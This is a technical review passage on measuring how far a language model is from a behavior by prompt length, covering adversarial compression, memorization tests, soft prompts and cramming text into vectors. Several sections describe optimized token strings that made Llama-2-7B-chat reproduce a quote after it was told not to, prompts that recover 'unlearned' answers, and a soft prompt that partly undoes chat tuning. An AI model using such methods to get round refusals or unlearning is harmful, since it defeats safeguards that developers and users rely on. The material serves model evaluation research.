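Making a model output one chosen token also falls far short of producing a behavior. The search found a separate prompt for each pair of passage and target, whereas a behavior needs one prompt that works across many inputs and usually controls many output tokens. A prompt that makes the next token a French word may not keep the rest of the reply in French. The prompts were an inefficient way to specify a token, too. With Falcon's vocabulary, naming one token takes 16 bits, while a ten-token prompt takes 160 if every token is given the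 same number of bits. The percentages are mostly of historical interest now, since all three models date from 2023.

### Getting a long text from a short prompt

Ten tokens of input for one token of output is a poor exchange. A better one may reveal that the model has stored the output. Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, use this idea to test whether a model has memorized a text, which is a question that comes up in copyright disputes. For a model M and a target text y, they define the adversarial compression ratio as

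ACR(M, y) = |y| / |x*|

where x* is the shortest string of tokens that makes M output exactly y under deterministic decoding. The denominator is Cosma's prompting complexity without the requirement that the prompt be readable. A training text counts as memorized if the ratio is above 1.

One older test of memorization gives the model the beginning of a text and checks whether it produces the rest. A developer can defeat that test by instructing the model not to recite. Another test accepts any prompt, so it counts every text the model can repeat on request as memorized. Requiring the prompt to be shorter than the text excludes plain copying, and searching over arbitrary prompts makes the test harder to evade.

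The search procedure, MiniPrompt, runs GCG inside a loop over prompt lengths. It starts with five random tokens and runs GCG for up to 200 steps to produce the target. If that succeeds, it starts again with one token fewer, and if it fails, it tries five more tokens and allows 20% more steps. It stops when the next prompt would be at least as long as one that has already worked, or no longer than one that has already failed.

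The line "To be or not to be, that is the question" has 12 tokens with its final period, and the shortest prompt found for it, "urgesTOBE quote!", has four. The ratio is 3, so the line counts as memorized. Schwarzschild and colleagues also give a 26-token text that begins "The power of light struck him". The shortest prompt found for it has 45 tokens, so the ratio is about 0.58 and the text does not count as memorized.

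The 45-token result is only an upper bound on the length of the shortest prompt, and probably not a tight one. Because MiniPrompt goes up in fives and down in ones, it must have succeeded at 45 tokens, failed at 44, and never tried 41, 42 or 43. A prompt that quotes the text and asks the model to repeat it would have perhaps 31 to 36 tokens. If the model can copy reliably, the true ratio is therefore at least 0.72. Only a prompt of 25 tokens or fewer would change the verdict, and the search can't rule one out.

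Schwarzschild and colleagues tested four kinds of text on Pythia-1.4B, a larger relative of the model in Nordby's chess experiment.

| Kind of text | Average ratio | Share with ratio above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Famous quotes | 1.17 | 48% |
| Wikipedia sentences from the training data | 0.58 | 8% |
| News sentences from after training | 0.40 | 0% |
| Random tokens | 0.21 | 0% |

The random strings are a weak control. By the counting argument, almost no random string can have a prompt shorter than itself on any model, so all 100 strings should fail the test even if it were useless for detecting memorization. Their average ratio of 0.21 means that the prompts found were about five times as long as their targets, while a prompt asking the model to copy a string would be only a few tokens longer than the string. Either Pythia-1.4B can't copy gibberish on request, or the search often missed prompts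 that would have made it do so.

The news sentences are more informative. The Associated Press published them in November 2023, well after the model was trained, but they resemble news articles in its training data. None of them passed, which suggests that ordinary fluent English is not easy to compress in this way.

GCG's gradients might be more useful for famous texts than for others, so Schwarzschild and colleagues repeated the experiment with a random search that uses no gradients. The random search was slightly worse at finding short prompts, but the four kinds of text showed the same general pattern. They also found that larger models compress more. The share of famous quotes with a ratio above 1 rose from 15% for a Pythia model with 410 million parameters to 56% for one with 12 billion.

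They then applied the test to models that were supposed to have forgotten something. When they asked Llama-2-7B-chat for a famous quote and added the two tokens "Iron imper", it produced a line that begins "Imperfection is beauty". The model refused the same prompt after they added an instruction not to give famous quotes, but a new search found another short string that produced the quote again. Only the optimized tokens count toward the ratio here, so the request for a quote is in effect part of the reference machine.

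Changing the weights did not always remove the texts either. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained Phi-1.5, a small model, on questions and answers about invented authors, then trained it to forget 5% of them. After 16 steps of this second training, the model could no longer complete any of the forgotten answers exactly, but prompts shorter than the answers could still produce a considerable share of them. These are the method's most useful results for an evaluator, because the search actually found the prompts. Showing that the model had truly forgotten the answers would require a lower bound on prompt length, which search can't give.

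### A ratio above 1 doesn't prove memorization

A model can also produce a long text from a short prompt because the text is predictable. Schwarzschild and colleagues give the example "count from 1 to 1000", which has a very high ratio even though the model may be computing the numbers. They set such cases aside. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder case. The hockey player Wayne Gretzky's line "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take" passed the compression test on Llama 2 13B, but so did a statement of similar length that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in the 2026 NBA Finals, years after the model was trained.

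This undermines the rule that a ratio above 1 means the text was memorized, but not the use of prompt length to measure complexity. Brunson's sentence needs only a short prompt, so it is simple relative to Llama 2 13B, whatever the reason. The short prompt doesn't show how the model came to need so little input.

To make that inference, Cooper and colleagues require a comparison with matched texts that the model can't have been trained on. Suppose we run the same search on 99 such texts and one suspect text, and the suspect has the highest ratio. If the model hadn't been trained on the suspect either, and it was otherwise the same kind of text, this would happen at most one time in 100. The threshold is then the highest ratio among the controls, which can be well above 1.

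The comparison also makes a weak search less of a problem. If the search overestimates prompt lengths equally often and by as much for unseen texts in both groups, the false-positive rate is still correct. However, the result only shows whether the suspect text stands out under this particular search, not how long the shortest prompt is.

### Checking every prompt

With real language models, nobody can compare the result of a search with the true optimum. In *Why Is Prompting Hard?*, Wenliang, Ruoss and colleagues (2026) studied models that predict sequences of zeros and ones, where the comparison is possible because there are only 65,534 prompts of up to 15 symbols. They tried all of these prompts on small neural networks and on the exact Bayesian predictor that such networks approximate.

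In one experiment, each training sequence records the flips of a coin that lands heads either 20% or 70% of the time, with both coins equally likely. The aim is to find a prompt that makes the predictor predict flips as if from the 70% coin. The best prompt is all heads, even though that coin lands tails 30% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds on the 70% coin by 0.7/0.2, or 3.5, and each tail multiplies them by 0.3/0.8, or 0.375. After five heads, the Bayesian predictor gives the next flip a 69.9% chance of heads, compared with 62.9% after three heads and two tails.

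Now suppose the target is a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, which never occurred in training, and only the next flip matters. The best prompt is the one that brings the predicted chance of heads closest to 60%. With at most three symbols, the best prompt has two heads and one tail, which gives 61.1%. No prompt of four to nine symbols does better. With ten symbols, the best prompt has five heads and five tails, which gives 59.8%. The next improvement comes at 35 symbols.

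Someone who stopped after raising the limit from three to nine would have seen the best length stay at three, and might have concluded that short prompts work best for this task. Wenliang and colleagues suggest that earlier reports of an advantage for short prompts on language models, including the one by Bhargava and colleagues, could partly come from insufficient search at longer lengths. Bhargava and colleagues ran GCG for as many trials at ten tokens as at four, although Falcon's vocabulary allows about 8 × 10²⁸ times as many ten-token prompts.

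As with grade-school math, the complexity here depends heavily on the threshold. One symbol is enough to get within 1.2 percentage points of 60%, but getting within 1.1 points takes three, within 1.0 takes ten, and within 0.2 takes 35. A small change in the required accuracy can change the complexity severalfold, even when the predictor is exact and the search is complete.

If search gets worse as prompts get longer, its errors won't cancel when we compare two behaviors. Suppose the shortest prompt for one behavior is 5 tokens and the shortest for another is 12. The search might find the 5-token prompt but nothing shorter than 20 tokens for the other behavior, so a gap of 7 would look like a gap of 15. Part of a large measured gap would then come from the difficulty of finding the longer prompt.

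A search with too little data can also miss the best prompt, because a prompt's score on a behavior is an average over sample inputs and many prompts can be almost equally good. Wenliang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 and Gemma-3 on film reviews and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write candidate prompts meant to induce positive or negative reviews. They needed around 1,700 reviews to have an even chance of identifying the best candidate, whereas prompt searches on large models typically use about 200 examples. Very short prompts again tended to score best, although the search covered only the candidates Gemini had written.

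The number of realistic examples needed to induce a behavior can be well above the length of the shortest sufficient prompt. In another experiment, models learned from records of players with different levels of skill, who repeatedly chose between two slot machines with unknown chances of paying out. A prompt showed eight choices and their results, and the model then had to play well on new machines. The best prompts showed a player who hardly explored and stuck with the machine that paid. Records of the most skilled player had to be about four times as long to induce equally good play.

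These models were trained on far simpler data than language models and had no post-training, and Wenliang and colleagues don't claim that the numbers carry over to language models. But the jumps in length and the odd-looking optimal prompts appear even with an exact Bayesian predictor, so they wouldn't necessarily disappear with larger models and better training.

### Readable prompts and optimized strings

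The prompts that GCG finds often look like noise. The 45-token prompt for the "power of light" text begins "latestholder \seating walls". GCG's score depends only on the probability of the target, so nothing pushes the search toward English. But many of the prompts contain hints of their targets. "urgesTOBE quote!" includes the first two words of its target, and "imper" is the start of "Imperfection".

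Wenliang and colleagues partly explain why strange prompts can be best. They show that, for tasks within the training distribution, the optimal prompt maximizes the information it carries about the desired output, minus a penalty for the mismatch between what the prompt is supposed to convey and how the trained model responds to it. People tend to overlook the penalty. For example, a run of heads is a bad description of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, but it is an excellent prompt for a predictor whose only other hypothesis is a coin that lands heads 20% of the time. Recognizing this requires knowing the training distribution, which we usually don't know for a language model.

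Limiting the search to plausible text, as Cosma does, makes the prompt's length closer to that of the shortest description the model can use. An unrestricted search looks for the shortest input that produces the output for any reason, including accidents of the weights unrelated to what the words mean. The unrestricted minimum suits an evaluator who worries about attackers with a search algorithm, or about a developer who has tied a behavior to a meaningless password. The restricted minimum better reflects what an ordinary user could get the model to do by asking.

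Optimized strings can also be fragile. "Iron imper" stopped working when one instruction was added in front of it, but the replacement string was nearly as short, so the measured length was more stable than the prompt itself. A complexity measure is based on the length, which is a reason not to dismiss the unrestricted version just because its prompts break easily.

The restricted version needs a rule for what counts as plausible. One prompt that got Llama-2 to produce a line of Albus Dumbledore's consisted of little more than "Harry Potter quoted" and "brave theme", and judges would disagree about whether to accept it. Scoring prompts by their code length under a language model, as Burden and colleagues did, avoids this yes-or-no decision because odd tokens have longer codes.

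Readable prompts are harder to search for with GCG, since swapping one token in a sentence usually ruins it. The film-review experiment instead used a language model to write the candidates, which limited the search to prompts that model suggested. A readable prompt may therefore be longer because it is limited to plausible text, because the search was weaker, or both. Searching is easier when the input can be any vectors, because the search can follow the gradient directly. GCG calculates how each embedding should move, but then has to approximate that move with a token from the vocabulary.

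## Counting trained input vectors

Prompt tuning trains the vectors by gradient descent and never converts them back into tokens, so a trained vector may not match the embedding of any token in the vocabulary. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) introduced the method as an efficient way to adapt one model to many tasks. Nordby later used the number of vectors to measure how far a model is from a behavior.

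To train a soft prompt of n vectors, we go through these steps:

1. Give the vectors starting values, such as the embeddings of common words or of the answers that the task allows.
2. Take a batch of training examples, convert each input to embeddings, and insert the n vectors in front of it.
3. Run the frozen model and compute the loss, which is low if the model gives the correct output a high probability.
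4. Calculate how the loss would change if each number in the vectors changed slightly. This calculation runs backwards through every layer of the model but leaves the weights alone.
5. Move the vectors a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then return to step 2 with new examples.

Lester and colleagues repeated this cycle 30,000 times, with 32 examples in each batch. For the largest model they used, which has 11 billion parameters, a prompt of five vectors has only 20,480 trained numbers.

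A soft prompt of n trained vectors can copy the embeddings of any n-token text prompt, so Li and Liang (2021) conclude in *Prefix-Tuning* that the best such prompt performs at least as well as any text prompt a token search can find. If no set of n vectors brings out a behavior, no n-token text prompt does either, so soft prompts could give a lower bound on prompt length, which a token search can't. But a failed training run doesn't establish that bound, because training may have missed a set of vectors that works.

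### Larger models needed fewer vectors

Lester and colleagues tested prompts of 1, 5, 20, 100 and 150 vectors on five sizes of T5, a family of Google models, using SuperGLUE, a set of eight English comprehension tasks. Most sizes needed more than one vector to do well, but the 11-billion-parameter model gave strong results with one. Going beyond 20 vectors helped only marginally at any size, and going beyond 100 seemed to slightly hurt the larger models' performance. *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023), a survey of methods for adapting models by training few parameters, reports that performance levels off at 20 vectors for T5-Large and 5 for the larger T5-XL.

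Lester and colleagues suggest that larger models need less of a signal to reach a target behavior. Part of the trend comes from counting in vectors, which are longer in larger models. Each vector has 4,096 numbers in the 11-billion-parameter model and only about 1,000 in T5-Large. Going from 20 vectors in T5-Large to one in the largest model therefore cuts the number of vectors twentyfold but the number of trained numbers only about fivefold. That is still a decrease, but it doesn't measure how many bits those numbers hold.

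The results also depended on how the model had been trained. T5 originally learned to fill gaps in text, and its outputs always began with a special marker. When Lester and colleagues used this version as the frozen model, only two of the five sizes worked well. On many tasks, the mid-sized models never learned to output a permitted answer and scored 0%. Three repeat runs gave similar results, so chance variation in training doesn't explain the failures. After some further training on ordinary text continuation, all five sizes worked reliably. Counting vectors on the original version would have suggested that the mid-sized models couldn't do these tasks, when the main obstacle was the output format they had learned.

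### Prefix tuning

Li and Liang's prefix tuning is easy to confuse with prompt tuning because it also adds trained positions in front of the input. A soft prompt supplies only the input vectors at those positions, and the model computes the activations, its intermediate values, as usual. Prefix tuning also sets the activations at those positions in every layer. A prefix of ten positions therefore has many more trained numbers than ten input vectors, and it can put the model into internal states that no input would produce.

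Li and Liang compared prefix tuning with training only the input embeddings on GPT-2 Medium, a model with 345 million parameters. The task was to turn tables of facts about restaurants into sentences. Prefix tuning scored 69.7 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human-written sentences. Training only the input embeddings scored 48.1 with one vector, 62.2 with 10 and 61.9 with 20. So a prefix length can't be used as a count of input vectors.

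Performance peaked with a prefix of about 10 positions on this kind of task and about 200 on summarizing news articles. Longer prefixes fit the training data better but did slightly worse on new inputs, which suggests overfitting.

Nordby chose prompt tuning because changing a model's internal operation might introduce a capability that inputs alone could not bring out. An evaluator who wants to know what a user could get from a model therefore needs to change only its inputs.

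### Conditional distance and saturation

Let L(M, D, n) be the loss of a model M on data D after we train n vectors. Nordby defines the conditional distance as the smallest number of vectors that brings the loss down to a threshold T:

C(M, D, T) = min { n : L(M, D, n) ≤ T }

If one vector is enough to produce a behavior, Nordby considers the behavior natural to the model. If it takes many vectors, he argues that the behavior needs a lot of information to specify and is unlikely to appear by chance. If no number of vectors is enough, the behavior is probably inaccessible through inputs alone.

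His tasks had no obvious threshold, so he relied mainly on a second measure, conditional saturation. This is the number of vectors at which adding another one stops helping. His printed formula is

S(M, D) = min { n : L(M, D, n+1) − L(M, D, n) ≤ ε }

where ε is the smallest improvement worth counting. The subtraction is the wrong way round. If an extra vector lowers the loss, the difference is negative and so below any positive ε. For example, one vector cut the loss of a Pythia model from 19.8 to 0.158 when the task was to repeat a single token. The printed difference is about −19.6, so the formula would put saturation at zero vectors, exactly where adding a vector helps most. The intended formula must be

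S(M, D) = min { n : L(M, D, n) − L(M, D, n+1) ≤ ε }

The slip doesn't seem to affect Nordby's results, since he judges saturation by looking at where the losses level off.

### Loss by number of vectors

Nordby trained soft prompts on Pythia models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, and on TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion. He used the same learning rate throughout and ran between 512 and 4,096 training steps, depending on the task. The table gives the loss on held-out data.

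| Task | Model | 0 vectors | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat a one-token string | Pythia-410M | 19.8 | 0.158 | 0.0003 | 0 | 0 |
| Repeat a five-token string | Pythia-410M | 17.3 | 2.24 | 1.56 | 1.40 | 0.0236 |
| Repeat a nine-token string | Pythia-410M | 15.46 | 2.82 | 1.82 | 0.557 | 0.0023 |
| Skip eight tokens ahead | Pythia-410M | 12.3 | 7.48 | 7.26 | 7.16 | 7.10 |
| Find a path on a small board | Pythia-410M | 3.69 | 1.08 | 0.635 | 0.544 | 0.588 |
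| Continue a chess game | Pythia-160M | 2.40 | 1.66 | 1.41 | 1.20 | 1.01 |
| Predict text from the model's own training set | Pythia-410M | 2.64 | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 |
| Predict web text after chat tuning | TinyLlama chat | 2.3342 | 2.3535 | 2.3071 | 2.2958 | 2.2935 |

The repetition results fit conditional distance best. Nordby inserted the vectors partway through a web page and trained them to make the model repeat a fixed string from then on. If the losses use natural logarithms, a loss of 0.0003 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of 99.97%. The nine-token string took 64 vectors to reach similar reliability. A single vector also worked better in larger models. On the one-token string, it brought the loss to 1.81 in the 70-million-parameter model, 0.177 in the 160-million-parameter model and 0.158 in the largest.

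Predicting text from Pythia's own training set served as a control. Pythia had already trained at length on this task, so Nordby expected no soft prompt to help, and none did. A large improvement would have suggested that the model had been predicting worse than it could.

In the skipping task, the vectors had to make the model predict the token eight places later than usual. One vector accounted for most of the improvement and the next 63 added little, but the final loss was still high. Nordby saw no obvious pattern in the outputs and suspects that the vectors may only have pushed the model toward common tokens. Early saturation normally suggests that a behavior is easy to elicit from the model, but it can also occur when the model stops making progress without learning the task, so a saturation count should be reported with the final loss.

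For pathfinding, the model received a small board with a start, a goal and some blocked squares, and had to write out the moves from start to goal. A small network computed each vector from the number of wasted and invalid moves Nordby wanted in the solution, much as the players' ratings determined the vectors for chess. On the smallest model, one vector reduced the loss from 4.00 to 1.15, but in Nordby's sample the model had learned only the format of the answers, and its moves had little to do with the board. With 64 vectors, the largest model solved one sample board perfectly and wrongly declared another unsolvable.

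Chess was the only task that Nordby took beyond 64 vectors. The 160-million-parameter model reached a loss of 0.944 with 256 vectors, 0.9215 with 512 and 0.9101 with 1,024, so it was still improving slightly at the end. The 70-million-parameter model stopped improving at around 512 vectors, with a loss of 0.994 at 512 and 0.995 at 1,024. The moves stayed mostly invalid, and many samples drifted into text that didn't resemble chess, so these counts measure how many vectors it takes to imitate the look of a game record and are little evidence of how far the model is from playing chess.

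Erkan, writing for the AI company Aleph Alpha, proposes using this effect by briefly training a soft prompt before testing a model's knowledge, so that a model that knows the answer isn't scored lower for failing to put it in the expected form. A measure of chess could separate knowledge from form in a similar way by scoring the legality of moves as well as the probability of each token.

### Partly undoing chat tuning

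Nordby also tested whether a soft prompt could make a chat model behave like the text predictor it came from. He trained soft prompts for TinyLlama from before and after its chat training, in both cases to predict ordinary web text.

Without vectors, the chat version had a loss of 2.3342 and the original 2.3097. Four vectors lowered the chat version's loss to 2.3071, slightly below the original's loss without vectors. However, the vectors also helped the original adjust to the web text, which differed a little from TinyLlama's training data, so it is fairer to compare the versions when both have vectors. With 64 vectors each, the chat version had a loss of 2.2935 and the original 2.2848, which shrank the gap from 0.0245 to 0.0087, or by nearly two-thirds.

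The soft prompt also changed the chat model's outputs. In one test, the system message was malicious and the user's message was meant to provoke controversy about a company. Without the soft prompt, the chat model ignored both messages, wrote itself a new question, and listed the best things about General Electric. With it, the model produced a sarcastic monologue about the executives of Goldman Sachs. But the prompted chat model still slipped into dialogue far more often than the original model did. Nordby attributes this to the training text, which contained so little formatted dialogue that nothing pushed the vectors to suppress it. Average loss on web text can therefore come close to the original model's while some effects of the chat training remain.

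Nordby takes the result as further evidence that fine-tuning is often shallow enough for an input to undo. The result shows only that an input can undo part of the fine-tuning in this one small model.

### When longer prompts do worse

On pathfinding, the largest Pythia model had a loss of 0.544 with 16 vectors and 0.588 with 64. The 160-million-parameter model also got worse, from 0.593 to 0.611, while the smallest one improved. If a model can ignore extra vectors, its best 64-vector prompt must be at least as good as its best 16-vector prompt. So either the two models that got worse can't fully ignore extra vectors, or training did not find the best 64-vector prompt.

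Nordby thinks the training was probably too short, as it was for most of his tasks. On pathfinding, most of the larger models' losses were still falling when he stopped. Overfitting is a less likely explanation because no run got through its training data even once. One test would be to start a new run from the 16 trained vectors and add 48 more. If the loss went back to 0.544 or lower, the original run had failed to find a good prompt.

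The control task points to the same problem on a smaller scale. A single trained vector raised the loss on Pythia's own training text from 2.64 to 2.66, although a vector with no effect would have left it unchanged.

Poor training can also reverse a comparison between behaviors. With a loss threshold of 1.6, the largest Pythia model needed 4 vectors to repeat the five-token string and 16 to repeat the nine-token one, among the lengths Nordby tried, which is the order we would expect. With a threshold of 1, the nine-token string still needed 16 vectors, but the five-token string needed 64. At 64 vectors, the shorter string had the higher loss in all three Pythia models. Nordby saw sudden jumps and setbacks in training on this task, and believes that better settings and more computing power would very likely have made the five-token result fit the expected order.

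Soft prompts are hard to train. *A Survey on Prompt Tuning* (2025) lists sensitivity to the learning rate and starting values among the method's main problems. The difficulty seems worse in small models like Nordby's. Lester and colleagues found that starting values mattered a great deal for small T5 models and hardly at all for the largest. *Optimizing Soft Prompt Tuning via Structural Evolution* (2026) also describes soft prompts as more sensitive to unstable training in models with fewer parameters. Nordby writes that a strong attempt to bring out a behavior would need more tuning of the settings and several separate runs, since the result can depend on the path training takes, but he had too little computing power for either.

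These problems affect his two measures differently. A badly trained prompt can only have a higher loss than the best prompt of its length, so a measured conditional distance is an upper bound, like the length of a text prompt found by search. The largest Pythia model got below a pathfinding loss of 0.6 with 16 vectors, so its distance at that threshold is at most 16. It reached only 0.635 with four vectors, but this doesn't prove that it needs more than four, since a longer run might have brought the loss below 0.6.

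Saturation gives neither an upper nor a lower bound, because it depends on the difference between two losses and either may be too high. It appears too early if training does worse on long prompts, and too late if training happens to do badly on a short one. Nordby notes that longer prompts can take longer to converge, so the first error is probably more common. The apparent saturation of pathfinding at 16 vectors could easily be an example of that error.

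Even with perfect training, the corrected saturation formula can put saturation too low because it compares each number of vectors only with the next. Going from 4 to 16 vectors lowered the chess loss by 0.21, an average of 0.0175 per vector. With ε set at 0.05, at least one of the added vectors must count as no improvement, so the formula would put saturation at 15 vectors or fewer. But the loss fell by another 0.29 between 16 and 1,024 vectors. For the chat version of TinyLlama, the loss rose with the first vector, so the formula gives a saturation of zero, although four vectors did better than none.

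A safer definition would compare each length with every greater one:

S*(M, D) = min { n : L(M, D, n) − L(M, D, m) ≤ ε for all m > n }

Under this definition, with the same ε of 0.05, chess on the 160-million-parameter model would saturate at 256 vectors among the lengths tested. For TinyLlama, an ε of 0.01 would give 16 vectors. The count still depends on good training, but a bad run at one length can no longer end it early.

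Known text prompts are an easy way to detect bad training. If a ten-token instruction produces a lower loss than ten trained vectors in the same position, the training has failed, because the vectors could have matched the instruction's embeddings.

### Soft prompts on larger models

Nobody seems to have repeated Nordby's measurements on larger models with more thorough training. The closest work is an engineering project, *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether soft prompts trained on models with 7 to 35 billion parameters could replace the weight changes made by reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful outputs, in this case on math, programming and multi-step computer tasks.

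They used pairs of models from before and after this training. For each pair, they collected answers from the later model, usually keeping only the correct ones, and trained 256 vectors to make the frozen earlier model reproduce them. They then measured the share of the later model's improvement that the soft prompt recovered:

R = (score with soft prompt − earlier model's score) / (later model's score − earlier model's score)

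The soft prompts recovered at least 90% of the improvement in 22 of 23 settings, which is strong evidence that they work for more than simple tasks and small models. The exact percentages are less certain, because Zhang and colleagues reported whichever version from each training run scored best on the test itself. In one of the 22 settings, the prompted model also received the later model's predictions of where the bugs were. Some improvements were so small that a few extra correct answers changed R a lot.

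They varied the number of vectors for one 20-billion-parameter model on math problems:

| Vectors | Share of the improvement recovered |
|---|---|
| 2 | 51.2% |
| 8 | 74.1% |
| 32 | 90.0% |
| 256 | 93.1% |
| 512 | 87.8% |

Two vectors were enough for half the improvement, and 32 for nine-tenths. But the 512-vector prompt did worse than the 256-vector one, even though Zhang and colleagues used the best version from each run. Nordby's pathfinding task also had a longest prompt that did worse than the one half its length. The training recipe also affected recovery. In a separate run with about twice as many training answers, 256 vectors recovered 96.1%. At a 95% threshold, 256 vectors would therefore be enough with the larger training set, but no tested length would be enough with the smaller one. When Zhang and colleagues followed one 256-vector prompt through training, its recovery peaked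 at 92.6% and ended at 85.7%, a bigger drop than the one between 256 and 512 vectors in the table.

Other recent work has found similar irregularities. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) tried up to eight vectors on a model that handles both images and text, and found no length that was best on all nine datasets. On one dataset, eight vectors cut the score from 27.6 to 5.9. On a set of aerial images, adding more vectors worsened results at one insertion position and improved them at another. *Efficient and Privacy-Preserving Soft Prompt Transfer for LLMs* (2025) tested transferred prompts of 5 to 200 vectors on RoBERTa-base, a small language model. Two of its four classification tasks had their best results with 200 vectors, while the other two had worse results with 200 than with 100. So Nordby's anomalies are not limited to his models or his single graphics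 card, and any count of vectors should be reported with results at several lengths, including zero.

A short soft prompt also doesn't guarantee that a short text prompt exists. Zhang and colleagues compared the probabilities that the 20-billion-parameter model gave to each next token before and after reinforcement learning. Adding the soft prompt to the earlier model closed 86.8% of the gap, mainly by making it question and check its intermediate results. Written instructions to check its work closed at most 2.1%. Zhang and colleagues tried a few instructions without searching for the best one, so a much better text prompt may exist. But each vector in this model has 2,880 continuous values and can vary far more than a choice of word can, and they caution that the length of a soft prompt is not a measure of information.

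## How much a soft prompt can carry, and what prompts cannot do

A soft prompt of n vectors, with d numbers per vector and b bits per number, takes n·d·b bits to store. A single vector of width 4,096 at 16 bits per number holds 65,536 bits, enough in principle to encode about 3,860 tokens at about 17 bits per token. The model may not be able to use all of this capacity, since many different vectors could have the same effect on it.

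### Cramming a text into one vector

In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) measured how much text a frozen model can reproduce from a single trained vector. They placed a separate random vector in front of each text and adjusted the vector for up to 5,000 steps to make each token more probable, given the vector and the tokens before it. They counted a length as a success if the model's most probable next token was correct more than 99% of the time. They tried 50 passages from old books at each length.

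On Llama-3.1-8B, the longest passages that passed had 1,568 tokens. They came from books the model may have seen in training, but the maximum was also 1,568 tokens for fan fiction that appeared after October 2024. For words drawn at random from a list of 100,000, the maximum was 792 tokens.

The random texts had to be shorter because the model can't predict them. In ordinary prose, it can predict many tokens by itself, so the vector only has to supply the rest. Kuratov and colleagues therefore also measured how many bits the vector removes from the text's code length. This reduction is Pass's value of a prompt, with a vector in place of the prompt.

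| Model | Nominal bits in one vector | Longest book passage, in tokens | Bits removed, books | Bits removed, random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12,288 | 80 | 396 | 501 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 32,768 | 160 | 793 | 1,108 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 32,768 | 512 | 2,120 | 2,265 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65,536 | 1,568 | 4,866 | 4,541 |

In the Llama models, a vector removed about the same number of bits from either kind of text. The model could reproduce a text if its code length was below that number. A longer text kept the remaining bits, so a 6,000-bit passage would still have around 1,100 bits left on Llama-3.1-8B.

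The random words also show that the bits come from the vector rather than from memorized text that it triggers, since no model had memorized these strings. Different strings need different vectors, so if most random strings of about 4,500 bits have a working vector, the model must respond differently to something like 2⁴⁵⁰⁰ vectors.

Even so, Llama-3.1-8B used only about 7% of the vector's nominal capacity, and Pythia-160M about 3%. Part of the gap exists because different vectors can encode the same text. When Kuratov and colleagues trained several vectors for one text from different starting values, the results were often far apart, and vectors on a straight line between two of them produced errors. The vector also takes more space than the raw characters of a 1,568-token passage, which need only about 0.8 times as much.

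Capacity grew almost in proportion to the number of vectors. Sixteen vectors let Llama-3.2-1B reproduce 7,168 tokens, 14 times as many as one vector did.

### Requiring an exact copy

Vectors that met the 99% standard could still fail when the model generated text on its own. The test used teacher forcing, which gives the model the correct earlier tokens at each step, so a wrong prediction did not affect later ones. In free generation, the model continues from its own output, including any errors. *Progressive Cramming* (Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues, 2026) reports one set of runs on Llama-3.1-8B in which the vectors scored 99.1% with teacher forcing but only 0.4% in free generation. The errors were concentrated in the first two tokens, so the text went wrong from the start.

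Their own method starts with the first token of the text and trains the vector until the model reproduces it. It then adds the next token, continues training the same vector, and repeats until it can't get a perfect copy within a fixed number of steps. Llama-3.1-8B reproduced an average of 1,438 tokens exactly, with a standard deviation of 380 across texts, so most of the original capacity remains under the stricter test.

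Pythia-1.4B reproduced 430 tokens exactly, up from 160 under the earlier study's looser standard, and its vectors removed 1,639 bits, up from 793. Better training therefore more than doubled the model's measured capacity. All of these capacities are lower bounds. Limiting each vector to 256 adjustable directions, which the training chose separately for each text, raised measured capacity further. Llama-3.1-8B went from 1,438 tokens to 1,697, and SmolLM2-1.7B, another small model, went from 335 to 957.

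Tarasov and colleagues also cut models down to their first few layers, repaired them with a little extra training, and measured them again. Qwen3-8B reproduced 119 tokens with one layer, 304 with four and 774 with all 36. They conclude that capacity always rises with depth, but SmolLM2-1.7B did better with eight layers (455 tokens) than with all 24 (335). The full SmolLM2-1.7B reached 957 tokens with the restricted search, so the 335 figure probably reflects poor training.

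A vector that reproduces a text can lower a model's accuracy when placed before that text, so it doesn't work like a summary. Llama-3.1-8B scored 61.9% on HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most plausible of four continuations of an opening passage. Its score fell to 40.8% when a vector encoding the passage was placed before the passage itself. On a test where the model had to write out its answers, such vectors reduced accuracy to almost zero, while a random vector reduced it very little.

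To find the cause, Tarasov and colleagues stopped the model from attending to the vector in some of its layers. Blocking this attention in the first several layers brought HellaSwag accuracy back to normal but ruined the reproduction of the text. The vector seems to dominate the early computation and interfere with the normal processing of other text.

### What a count of vectors leaves out

The cramming results undermine Nordby's view that a behavior is natural to a model if one vector can produce it. One vector can make a model recite several hundred random words, which is hardly a natural behavior. Nearly all such strings need a text prompt about as long as themselves. A vector can supply roughly 4,900 bits to Llama-3.1-8B, which is more than the 4,358-bit program that brought Olmo3-32B to 72% on grade-school math. The models differ, but the comparison gives a rough sense of how much one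 vector can specify.

The Occam bound, which limits how much worse a chosen prompt can do on new inputs than on the examples used to choose it, leads to the same conclusion. If we count a vector as its nominal 65,536 bits, we need about a million examples to limit the drop to 15 percentage points. A 48-bit text prompt needs fewer than a thousand. A soft prompt may still generalize well, but its short length doesn't guarantee it.

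A high count doesn't show that a behavior contains much information, either. In Nordby's repetition task, Pythia-410M needed 64 vectors to repeat a nine-token string reliably. Specifying nine tokens from Pythia's vocabulary takes only about 140 bits, and a single vector removed 431 bits of uncertainty about book text in the same model. Nordby's vectors had to work in the middle of many web pages, while each crammed vector only had to produce one text from a fixed starting point. He also used a learning rate one-tenth as high. The 64 vectors probably reflect the difficulty of finding an input that works in many contexts, and the quality of the training, much more than the length of the string.

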